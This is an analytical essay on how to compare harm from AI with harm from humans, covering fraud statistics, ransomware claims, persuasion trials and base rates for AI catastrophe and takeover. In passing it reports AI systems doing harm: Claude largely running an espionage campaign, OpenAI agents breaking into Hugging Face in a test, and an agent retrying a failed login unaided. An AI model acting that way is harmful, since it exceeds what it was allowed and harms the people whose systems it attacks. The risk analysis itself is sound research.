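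In that survey, the critical reason was the last failure in the chain of events leading to a crash, and the report warns against reading it as the cause or as a finding of fault. If a driver takes a wet, badly designed bend slightly too fast and skids, the critical reason is the driver's speed, though a better road surface or a lower speed limit might also have prevented the crash. As in Rothman's model of causes, the share of crashes that safer drivers could prevent and the share that safer roads could prevent can add up to more than 100%. In 2022, Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, criticised the use of the figure because it draws attention away from roads, vehicles and regulation.

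The claim also assumes that software that replaces a driver makes no mistakes of its own. Uber's system made several before the fatal crash in Tempe, but investigators named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause, so even that death could be counted as human error.

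## What AI adds to harm that people intend

A driverless car replaces a human driver, but a criminal who uses AI still commits the crime. If a fraudster clones a woman's voice to trick her father out of $5,000, the fraudster chose to commit the crime and the software helped, so it isn't useful to classify the harm as caused by either AI or a human. It is more useful to ask whether the father would have lost the money without the cloned voice, and how much harm such tools add across all frauds.

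Deliberate harm is the product of three factors:

harm = attempts × success rate × damage per success

AI can change the number of attempts, their success rate and the damage each success does. Attempts can rise because AI is cheap and supplies skills that people lack. Scammers who speak no German, for example, can now write fluently to pensioners in Munich. The success rate can rise if messages become more convincing, but it can also fall if the extra messages go to less promising targets or if people learn to distrust a familiar voice on the phone. Damage per success can rise if AI helps a gang find richer victims or keep up a deception for months. These changes multiply, so 50% more attempts with a 20% lower success rate would raise total harm by 20% if damage per success stayed the same.

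AI can also replace an older method without adding any harm. A romance scammer who used to steal a stranger's holiday photos might now generate photos with AI instead. The fraud becomes AI-linked, but the victim loses the same amount of money.

Defenders use AI too. Banks use it to spot suspicious payments, and Mengesha and colleagues note that Anthropic reported in September 2025 that AI models had become useful in practice for finding and fixing security flaws. Better defences lower the success rate of all attempts, including those made without AI.

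### Half of all frauds, a tenth more losses

Suppose that in a country without AI, criminals make 100,000 fraud attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $5,000. The table compares this with three versions of the same country with AI. In each of those versions, half of the attempts and half of the successful frauds involve AI. All the figures are invented.

| | Attempts | Success rate | Total losses | Losses to frauds using AI | Added harm |
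|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100,000 | 2% | $10 million | – | – |
| AI replaces older methods and allows some new attempts | 110,000 | 2% | $11 million | $5.5 million | $1 million (+10%) |
| AI only replaces older methods | 100,000 | 2% | $10 million | $5 million | 0 |
| AI allows new attempts, but banks also use it | 110,000 | 1.6% | $8.8 million | $4.4 million | −$1.2 million (−12%) |

In the second row, criminals make 55,000 attempts with AI. They would have made 45,000 of these anyway by older methods, so 10,000 are new. A newspaper could correctly report that half of all frauds use AI and that victims lost $5.5 million to them, but AI added only $1 million to losses. AI could account for the same share of frauds while adding no harm, or while preventing more fraud than it causes. If none of the 55,000 attempts would have happened without AI, it would have added the full $5.5 million.

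### What the FBI counts as AI-related

The best official figures on AI and fraud come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports from the public. Its report for 2025 was the first to count AI-related complaints separately. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* puts these at 22,364, with losses of $893 million. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* gives totals of 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses, so AI-related cases made up 2.2% of complaints and 4.3% of losses. Romance and similar confidence scams led to about the same losses, which IC3 puts at $929 million.

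A complaint counts as AI-related if it mentions AI, so the label depends largely on what victims notice and write down. Someone who exchanged messages with a chatbot for months may still believe it was a person. But a victim whose money went into a fake "AI trading system" might mention AI even if the criminals never used any.

The FBI says the AI figures could be too low, as iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports. SecureWorld's article on the FBI's report, *FBI*, calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling", which is probably right for losses to frauds that used AI. But the harm that AI added could be well below that figure, because some of the victims would have lost their money to a fraud without AI.

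Complaints that mention AI also involve larger losses, about $40,000 on average compared with $21,000 for all complaints. This might suggest that AI nearly doubles the damage per success. But about 20% of the AI-related complaints concern investment fraud, compared with 7% of all complaints, and investment fraud is by far the costliest type. Using Mengesha and colleagues' figures for investment fraud, the averages can be split:

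| Average loss per complaint | Complaints that mention AI | All complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $144,000 | $118,000 |
| Everything else | $14,500 | $13,100 |
| All types | $40,000 | $21,000 |

The difference shrinks to a little over 20% for investment fraud and about 11% for everything else. AI may make frauds somewhat more damaging, but people who lose more may also write longer complaints and be more likely to mention AI.

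It is also unclear how many investment frauds use AI. About 4,400 of the 73,000 complaints in 2025, or 6%, mention it. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that 85% of the complaints concern cryptocurrency investment scams, a type that the FBI associates with AI-generated images, audio and video. The true share could be anywhere from 6% to 85%, or higher.

Investment fraud grew quickly without chatbots, which is a reason to doubt that AI accounts for most of the losses. Investment fraud losses reported to the FBI rose from $1.45 billion in 2021 to $3.31 billion in 2022, nearly all of it before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. From 2024 to 2025, they rose by about a third, from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion. Nobody knows how fast they would have grown since 2022 without chatbots.

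### The claim that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks

Criminals use ransomware to lock an organisation's files until it pays. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by researchers at MIT Sloan and the company Safe Security, claimed that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024.

To get this number, they labelled eight criminal groups as users of AI and counted every attack by those groups as AI-driven. The eight groups carried out 2,272 of the 2,811 recorded attacks, or 80.83%. LockBit had the most with 815, followed by RansomHub with 548 and Akira with 314. Under this method, if one member of LockBit had used a chatbot to polish an email, all 815 of the group's attacks would count as AI-driven, including any that needed only a stolen password.

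The evidence that the groups used AI at all was also weak. For four of the eight, which account for three-quarters of the 2,272 attacks, the source given next to the group's name is an advisory from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Gooding (2025) writes in *Security Community Slams MIT-Linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* that none of the advisories the paper cites mention AI. For Akira, the source is a web page about AI-driven attacks that the group was supposedly "poised to unleash" in 2025. Siegel and colleagues cite a security firm's research describing the Funksec group as AI-powered, but Funksec had only 74 attacks, or 2.6% of the total. They also present WannaCry and NotPetya as AI-powered, although these programs spread in 2017 by exploiting flaws in Windows and used no AI.

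The security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" and said it relabelled ordinary ransomware operations without proof. Marcus Hutchins, another well-known researcher, mocked its methods, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. Gooding also sees a conflict of interest, because Safe Security sells an AI-driven product for assessing cyber risk and the paper urges companies to adopt AI for that purpose. Gooding's own article appeared on the blog of Socket, a security company. MIT Sloan took the paper off its website and announced a revised version, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*. The revised version does not appear to have come out.

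The critics didn't deny that criminals use AI. Gooding cites the EU's cybersecurity agency, which found that criminals used it for phishing emails and voice cloning, but that ransomware relying on AI existed only as a demonstration. That may have changed. SoftwareSeni's *AI-powered cybersecurity and the offence-defence arms race* describes a case called JADEPUFFER, which the security firm Sysdig disclosed in July 2026, in which an AI agent reportedly recovered from a failed login in 31 seconds without human help. This is a second-hand account on a company blog, and one case in 2026 would not make the 80% figure for 2023 and 2024 more accurate.

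### Attempts that nobody records

Waymo records how many miles its cars drive, but nobody has a similar count of criminals' attempts to break into banks, since most failed attempts go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues therefore label the trends for AI-enabled cyberattacks and deepfake investment scams "unclassifiable", meaning that the evidence can't show whether harm is growing faster than exposure.

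For cyberattacks, they used two annual reports by the telecoms company Verizon and looked at financial companies with at least 1,000 employees. Confirmed data breaches made up about 87% of the recorded incidents at these companies in the first report and about 96% in the second. These percentages probably overstate how often attacks succeed, because companies probably dealt with most failed attacks themselves and called in outside investigators only after a breach.

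Even the direction of the trend is uncertain. Recorded breaches at the large companies fell from 117 to 50, while those in the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. But 892 of the 1,300 were at companies of unknown size, and the organisations that supply Verizon with data change from year to year.

Even if breaches in the sector really rose by 40%, the rise could have opposite explanations. If AI helped attackers make ten times as many attempts, the success rate would have fallen by 86%, so defences would have improved greatly. If the number of attempts stayed the same, the success rate would have risen by 40%. An insurer or a regulator would want to respond differently to these two situations, but couldn't tell them apart from breach counts alone.

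No source separates the financial sector's breaches by whether the attackers used AI, so Mengesha and colleagues assume that nearly all sophisticated attackers now use it in some way. That assumption seems reasonable, but it makes the label "AI-enabled" useless for measuring added harm, because it leaves almost no attacks without AI to compare against.

Verizon's 2026 report includes data from Anthropic on 793 "threat actors" who had broken Anthropic's rules. The typical one sought AI's help with about 15 attack techniques. Overall, Verizon believes AI mostly automates and scales up known methods. This fits the state-backed espionage campaign in which Claude did most of the work, and suggests that AI has so far affected the number of attempted attacks more than it has created new kinds of attack.

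Deepfake investment scams have a similar problem. The relevant exposure is the number of times someone tries to lure a US resident into such a scam, including every video that people scroll past, and nobody has that number. Security companies report large increases, such as a 1,300% rise in deepfake fraud attempts against contact centres in one year, but these figures concern other kinds of fraud. The number of victims is almost as uncertain, since surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or consumer organisation. Mengesha and colleagues guess that attempts are rising faster than losses, perhaps because people are learning to recognise the scams, but they consider the evidence too weak to support a classification.

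### A laboratory trial with novices

In an experiment, researchers can observe every attempt and decide at random who gets AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) used such an experiment to test whether large language models (LLMs) could help beginners acquire the skills needed to make a virus. Of 153 participants with little or no relevant laboratory experience, 77 had access to LLMs and the internet, and 76 had only the internet. They worked in a laboratory for eight weeks without guidance, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy.

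The main outcome was completing three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people with LLMs (5.2%) and five people without them (6.6%) completed all three.

The trial does not rule out that the LLMs had an effect. With only nine successes in total, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate with LLMs runs from about a quarter of the rate without them to 2.6 times that rate. Before the trial, the researchers had assumed success rates of 40.4% with LLMs and 18.8% without. Because the actual rates were so low, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

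Other results point towards a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with LLMs succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, the LLM group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Using a statistical model that combined all the tasks, they estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test.

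The trial is still evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025. The companies' usual safety classifiers were off, so participants may have had more help than an ordinary user gets. Even so, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences or materials, and a beginner may not recognise such errors. Participants who used the LLMs more did no better in the cell-growing task.

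But the models in the trial by Hong and colleagues are now more than a year old, and GPT-5 became available only partway through. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with newer models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst-case risk from the most advanced AI. Someone with more training might also get much more out of the same LLM, because they would know which questions to ask.

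The trial measured only part of one factor, the success rate. The participants didn't have to obtain the materials or set up a laboratory, and none of them wanted to hurt anyone. The number of people who would try to make a dangerous virus, and the damage they could do, require other evidence. (Low success rates matter less when a single success could be catastrophic.)

### Election deepfakes

Before the 2024 elections, many people feared that voters would be flooded with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases from that year, collected by the magazine WIRED, and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Journalists in Venezuela, for example, used AI-generated presenters to protect themselves from the government.

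For each deceptive case, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that similar content would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, for instance by hiring a voice actor or a video editor. One video that WIRED had listed as AI-generated turned out to feature a hired actor. On this evidence, AI mostly replaced older methods that political campaigns could already afford.

This argument is good for single fakes but weaker for large numbers of them. Making 10,000 different videos at $300 each would cost $3 million, which few campaigns would spend, but AI could make them for a small fraction of that. The 78 cases were also only the ones journalists had found, and the study didn't measure how any of them affected votes.

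Later counts don't settle this either. In 2026, the AI Incident Database added a cluster of cases about Kosovo's election because an editor had searched for them. A list of fakes also can't show how many people changed their minds. The more recent research on persuasion is mostly about chatbots that argue with one person at a time, not fakes. Political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI for such conversations.

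### Persuasion by chatbot

The largest direct comparison of AI and human persuaders is Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In four experiments with 6,923 people, AI systems and humans tried to change someone's mind in a text chat. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The results are relative to people who chatted about something unrelated to politics:

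- AI systems moved people by about 13 points.
- Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points.
- Professional canvassers moved them by 6.9 points.
- Ordinary online workers moved them by 4.7 points.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a human, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

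The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

A fraudster might use the same ability to persuade people to give money to him instead of to Save the Children. How much harm this would add depends partly on cost. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, so a ten-minute conversation cost about £23 if they held one at a time. A chatbot can hold thousands of conversations at once for far less each, so AI could increase the number of attempts even more than it increases the success rate. However, the participants had agreed to a paid study, and few people would give a stranger's chatbot ten minutes.

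Hackenburg and colleagues also stress that the benefits of AI persuasion depend on what it replaces. If a party replaced misleading leaflets with an accurate chatbot, its voters could become better informed. But accuracy varied widely between models, and some were far less accurate than the human persuaders. Participants could hardly tell how accurate their partner was. The correlation between the share of a partner's claims that were false and participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up was only 0.05.

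Most of the effect also faded. The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations in the policy experiments. The effect of AI in those experiments had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied. The effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after four and a half months. So a campaign that replaced human persuaders with AI could expect a lasting gain of about 1.5 points per conversation, assuming that voters responded like the people in the study and that its opponents didn't also switch to AI.

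## What past harm says about future risk

Most people who compare the harm done by AI with the harm done by humans want to know about harm that hasn't happened yet. Two common arguments start from the record and reach opposite conclusions. One says that AI is the smaller risk:

1. AI systems have killed far fewer people than humans have.
2. Future harm will resemble past harm, so AI will go on killing fewer people.
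3. Whatever will kill fewer people is the smaller risk.
4. So AI is a smaller risk than humans are.

The other says that disaster is coming:

1. The number of recorded AI incidents is rising.
2. The rise reflects a real increase in harm, and it will continue.
3. The more incidents there are, the closer a catastrophe is.
4. So a catastrophe is near.

Few people defend the reassuring argument in print so bluntly. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, comes close, but it relies on past warnings instead of past deaths. It calls fear of AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, such as a 1964 claim that the world had entered an age of famine. In 2019 a pundit warned that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions, and CSIS counts this as a failure because Covid-19 killed 7 million people in three years. But a terrible pandemic did begin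 within about a year of the warning, and the WHO estimates about 15 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone. A list of failed warnings also leaves out the ones that came true. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) describes a similar pattern of failed predictions but grants that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should judge separately.

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) reaches a related conclusion without counting deaths. It argues that a "rogue human" using AI is more likely than a rogue AI to cause any harm the rogue AI might, and will do so sooner. That is a reason to worry about people first, but AI could still make those people much more dangerous.

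Globaia's *Already Happening* charts 147 incidents, with a steep rise after 2022, and warns that deployment is outpacing evaluation. It acknowledges that the rise partly reflects wider use and better reporting, and it concludes that documented harm follows deployment rather than capability. The chart is therefore weak evidence that a catastrophe is near. *Already Happening* also says the AI Incident Database has over 5,000 entries, but these are probably reports rather than separate incidents. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives 5,499 reports on 1,366 distinct incidents as of March 2026.

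Both arguments depend on the premise that future harm will have causes similar to those of the recorded harm. The optimist must also assume that the rate of harm will stay low, while the pessimist must assume that the trend will continue and that small incidents and catastrophes have similar causes.

### How little four years can rule out

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the world has had about four years of widespread chatbot use without an AI catastrophe. Suppose that the probability of one is *p* each year and that the years are independent. The probability of four years without a catastrophe is then (1 − *p*)⁴. Setting this to 5% gives the highest value of *p* that the record allows at the 95% confidence level:

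p = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 53%

(The rule of three would give 75%, but that approximation works only when there are many opportunities.)

| Years without a catastrophe | Highest annual probability compatible with the record |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 70 | 4.2% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Hardly anyone believes the annual risk is close to 53%, but the reasons for doubting it must come from evidence other than the four-year record, such as what current systems can do or how other technologies have turned out. The record doesn't support pessimists either, since there would be a 92% chance of four quiet years even if the risk were 2% a year.

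A longer record is only useful if the systems in it are similar enough to the ones being assessed. Counting from 1956, when AI began as a research field, would give 70 years without the event in question and an upper limit of about 4% a year. But that count would treat a chess program from the 1970s as evidence about an agent that can run commands on a company's servers.

A Bayesian analyst would combine the record with a *prior*, an estimate made before seeing the data. If the analyst began by treating every annual probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely, four quiet years would bring the average estimate down to about 17%. Someone who began confident that the risk was 0.01% would barely change their estimate. With so little data, the result depends mostly on the prior.

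The record is much more informative about frequent harm. If chatbots poisoned 100,000 people a year with bad recipes, hospitals would have noticed.

### When the average misleads

A distribution has a *heavy tail* if a few extreme events account for most of the total. Suppose that AI systems kill 500 people in an ordinary year, and that there is also a 0.01% chance each year of a disaster that kills 100 million. The disaster adds

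0.0001 × 100,000,000 = 10,000

expected deaths a year, 20 times as many as the ordinary harm. Yet there is a 99.96% chance that four years of records would contain no such disaster, and anyone who averaged them would get 500.

The 0.01% is an assumption chosen for illustration, and nobody has measured the real figure. If the chance were one in 200,000, the disaster would add as many expected deaths as the ordinary harm, and at one in a billion it would add a tenth of a death. Road crashes, homicides and organised violence kill about 1.8 million people a year, and AI would need a 1.8% annual chance of the same disaster to match that in expected deaths, so the example doesn't show that AI is a greater risk than humans. It shows only that we can't infer low expected harm from a low death count.

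The average of past harms can understate risk when the worst possible events mostly haven't happened, as data on war show. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people, and scaled the deaths to the world population of 2015. The best-fitting distribution had such a heavy tail that its mean was infinite. No war can kill more people than there are, so they capped deaths at 7.2 billion and calculated the mean implied by the fitted distribution. It was 1.9 to 2.9 times the average of the recorded wars, depending on the minimum size of war they included. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) gives a ratio of 3.3 to 3.8, so the size of the correction is uncertain.

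Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Above about 7,000 battle deaths, their sizes fit a *power law*:

P(a war kills more than x) ∝ x^(−0.53)

A war ten times as large is only about 70% less likely, so roughly 30% of wars that kill 100,000 soldiers would go on to kill a million, and 30% of those would kill 10 million. Clauset points out that if Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now, about 180 million people would be 17 cm tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone who measured a few hundred people in the street would probably miss all the giants and get the average badly wrong.

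Clauset used this model to test whether large wars have become rarer since the Second World War. There were 19 wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and 5 from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. But when he simulated histories with a constant risk of war, about 62% had a period at least as peaceful as 1940 to 2003. The present pattern would have to last about another 100 years to be strong evidence that the risk has fallen. In the model, a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War has a 43% chance of occurring in any century.

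Large wars may still have become rarer. Clauset concedes that with so few of them his test could miss a moderate decline, and there are separate reasons to think that alliances and trade make war less likely. But two centuries of data aren't enough to settle the question, so four years of AI incidents can't establish how likely an AI catastrophe is.

The human death toll also has a heavy tail. Clauset's model implies a war the size of the Second World War every 161 years. Such wars would average more than 100,000 battle deaths a year, although almost every year would have none. So a count of recent human violence also leaves out part of the risk.

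Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, object to comparing deaths from epidemics with deaths from car accidents or falls from ladders, because only epidemics can multiply. In his book, Taleb gives the example of Ebola, which reportedly killed only two Americans in 2016. If 2 billion people suddenly died, Ebola would be a much more likely cause than diabetes, even though diabetes kills many more people in an ordinary year.

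It isn't clear whether harm from AI is more like deaths from ladder falls, which don't multiply, or Ebola cases, which can. A driverless car that misjudges a bend can kill only a few people, however many such cars there are. An AI system that helped someone make a virus, or that copied itself across the internet, might do harm that multiplied. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) shows mathematically how systems that jump suddenly past a critical threshold can produce heavy-tailed damage. But Perrier notes the lack of data on AI risk, so the paper can't show that real AI systems behave this way.

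### Systems that change and fail together

People will be using different AI systems in five years, so past rates of harm are a less reliable guide to future risk. The risk could rise or fall. The biology trial that found no large benefit from chatbots, for example, used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help a novice more. Newer systems can also be safer, as the estimated fall in the share of bad responses to suicidal users suggests.

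The uses of AI systems also change. If a chatbot invents a refund policy, the company may lose a few hundred dollars, but an agent with access to the company's bank account could lose much more. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), an analysis of how to insure AI agents, reports that incidents per unit of use seem to be falling while the largest losses per incident seem to be rising. It contrasts Air Canada's chatbot, which gave a customer a false refund policy in 2022, with a 2025 lawsuit in which a Minnesota solar company claimed that false statements by Google's AI search had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Two cases are too few to establish a trend, and the solar company's loss is an allegation. But if the analysis is right, the incident rate could fall while the risk of a very large loss rises.

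Copies of the same model can also fail together. Suppose 10,000 doctors each have a 0.1% chance of making a fatal mistake on any given day, a rate set far too high to keep the arithmetic simple. About 10 patients die each day, and almost never more than 30. Then suppose one AI model replaces all the doctors. On 999 days out of 1,000 it makes no fatal mistakes, but on the remaining day a faulty update causes every copy to make one, and 10,000 patients die.

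| | Average deaths per day | Deaths on a typical day | Deaths on the worst day in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 doctors | 10 | About 10 | About 20 |
| 10,000 copies of one model | 10 | 0 | 10,000 |

The averages are the same, but there is a 69% chance that the AI model would cause no deaths in its first year. A hospital that compared the two records after such a year would think the model was safe.

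Ordinary software already fails in many places at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Humans can fail together too, for instance when an army follows a bad order, but ten thousand doctors don't all forget the same drug interaction at once. Insurers usually manage risk by spreading it over many customers, and shared failures undermine this. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that if one event can cost more than all the other claims combined, selling more policies can increase an insurer's risk faster than the premiums can cover it.

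### What survivors can observe

Some disasters would leave nobody to record them. Taleb's book describes existential risks as "necessarily absent in past data", so humanity's survival so far can't by itself show that extinction is unlikely.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), argue that this biases estimates of very destructive events in general. Suppose a huge asteroid hits 200 of 1,000 planets with intelligent life, and the inhabitants survive on only 20 of those 200. That leaves 820 inhabited planets, 20 of which have been hit. If the inhabitants of all 820 combined their histories to estimate the risk, they would get 20 in 820, or 2.4%, when it was really 20%. The error is larger for deadlier events.

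Some philosophers, including Teruji Thomas in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), deny that there is a bias. On one version of this view, the survivors should also treat their own survival as evidence of a low risk, because life is more likely to survive where asteroids are rare. This evidence can offset the missing records.

The dispute hardly matters for most AI disasters. If an AI system had caused a million deaths in 2024, billions of people would have survived to notice. The absence of such a disaster is therefore evidence of lower risk, although four years without one is weak evidence. Survivorship bias matters only for events that could kill nearly everyone, and the record would be little help in estimating the risk of those anyway.

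### The case for base rates

History is still useful despite these problems, because without it there may be little to restrain guesses about the future. Someone who says AI has no precedent can describe in detail how it kills everyone or how it cures every disease, but has no record to check either story against.

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Steinhardt argues for starting with base rates, because stories are usually too specific to be probable and good forecasters look first at how often similar things have happened. He counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. For events that killed at least 10%, he estimates a rate of 0.2% a year, or about 5% over 25 years.

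All 11 were wars, famines or epidemics. People invented many technologies over those centuries, and none directly caused a catastrophe on this scale, so a technology's newness is a poor reason to expect one. Looking at what the causes had in common, Steinhardt notes that epidemics and invasive species copy themselves and meet victims that haven't adapted to them, while armies coordinate large numbers of people. He thinks AI could do both, and guesses that it adds 10 percentage points to the historical risk of 5% over 25 years.

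In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity. They expect it to change the world over decades, because companies and public bodies are slow to adopt new tools for important work. That would give people time to find faults before much depends on AI. This is a better argument than a count of deaths because it explains why the future might resemble the past. But some dangers may arise before adoption. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had used them for that purpose.

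In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that there is no good reference class for extinction caused by AI, and that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of its probability. If they are right, this weakens confident claims that the risk is tiny as much as confident claims that it is large.

### How far the reference classes spread

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff tried to find base rates for a catastrophe caused by artificial general intelligence (AGI) that surpasses humans. The table shows his estimates of the chance of extinction over fifty years, based on four reference classes.

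| Reference class | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more capable species | 0 | 67% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0 | 0.056% |
| Past inventions that might have seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% |
| AI systems so far | 0 | 0.1% |

The 67% is the share of genera (groups of related species) of large animals that died out shortly after humans arrived. The figure is much lower for broader groups than humans. Of the four genera of great apes, only ours has caused such extinctions, as far as Freitas-Groff knows, so the average for great apes is 17%. For all 72 genera of primates, it is 0.9%. We can't tell from the extinctions whether a superhuman AI belongs with humans, great apes or primates as a whole.

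Steinhardt's account of extinction helps a little with that choice because it looks at causes. Most predators don't wipe out their prey, because the prey evolve defences and the predators starve if prey become rare. Humans hunted some species to extinction because they reached places where the animals had never met them, and could live on other food in the meantime. The corresponding questions for AI are whether it would depend on humans and whether humans would have time to adapt. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* questions the species analogy but similarly proposes "checkpoints" on any path to extinction that would show when the danger was becoming more pressing.

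The estimates for inventions also depend on how finely inventions are counted. No invention has caused human extinction, so Freitas-Groff uses a standard prior, which gives a probability of 1 / (2*n* + 2) that the next invention will cause extinction after *n* that did not. His estimate of 6.3% corresponds to about 7 threatening inventions and his estimate of 0.6% to about 81. Counting gunpowder, dynamite and the machine gun separately therefore gives a lower risk than counting them together as weapons.

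He based his estimates from existing AI systems on the AI Incident Database, and he calls them uninformative. At the time, he found at most a few dozen incidents in which AI systems had killed people, and no statistical distribution fitted them well. Both opening arguments rely on this same reference class of existing AI systems.

Overall, Freitas-Groff puts the chance of extinction from AGI by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. Critics call this kind of exercise "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps citing the reference class it prefers. He replies that the exercise at least shows which comparison a person must accept to reach a high or low number. That seems right, and it is more useful than his averages, which depend on weights he chose.

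### What forecasters expect

Another approach is to ask people who have thought about the question. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for experts and for superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on ordinary questions. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports the results. A "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table gives the median estimates for events by 2100. The expert estimates for AI and nuclear risk come from specialists in each subject.

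| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.4% | 3% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

Spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, the superforecasters' 2.1% chance is about 0.027% a year. Ten percent of humanity is about 800 million people, so their estimate implies at least 215,000 expected deaths a year from AI catastrophes, several hundred times the 500 deaths in the earlier example. The experts' 12% implies at least 1.2 million, about two-thirds of the 1.8 million deaths a year on the human side.

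The superforecasters considered AI a smaller risk than nuclear war, which could support the view that humans are more dangerous, but the AI experts' figure is higher than the nuclear experts' figure. However, people who fear AI may be more likely to become experts in AI risk, and superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, not on disasters that have never happened.

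In a 2025 follow-up, the institute found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts an 8.6% chance, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. This happened in July 2025. The result makes their forecasts of slow progress less credible, but a system that is better at mathematics is not necessarily more likely to kill people.

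The institute also had people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical discuss the question for weeks in 2023. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was still about 20%, and the sceptics' was about 0.1%. Much of the disagreement was about reference classes. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to other species when humans arrived.

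Other surveys cover different outcomes. In 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, who gave a median probability of 5% to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, defines "catastrophic" harm as over 1 million deaths or over $100 billion in damage. Covid-19 would easily meet that definition but not the 2022 tournament's, which required about 800 times as many deaths. Comparing percentages from the two without checking the definitions would be a serious mistake.

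### When small accidents predict large ones

Engineers can learn from near misses even when no catastrophe is on record. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. They realised their mistake in time. In March 1979, much the same sequence led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer.

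The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since then used *precursor analysis* to estimate how close such events came to disaster. For each event, analysts ask which safeguards had failed, which were still working, and how likely the remaining ones were to fail as well. They can then add up the results:

expected accidents = sum of the probabilities that each event would have become an accident

If there are ten events in 1,000 reactor-years, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in core damage, the expected number of core-damage accidents is 0.01. That is one per 100,000 reactor-years, a rate too low to measure by waiting for accidents.

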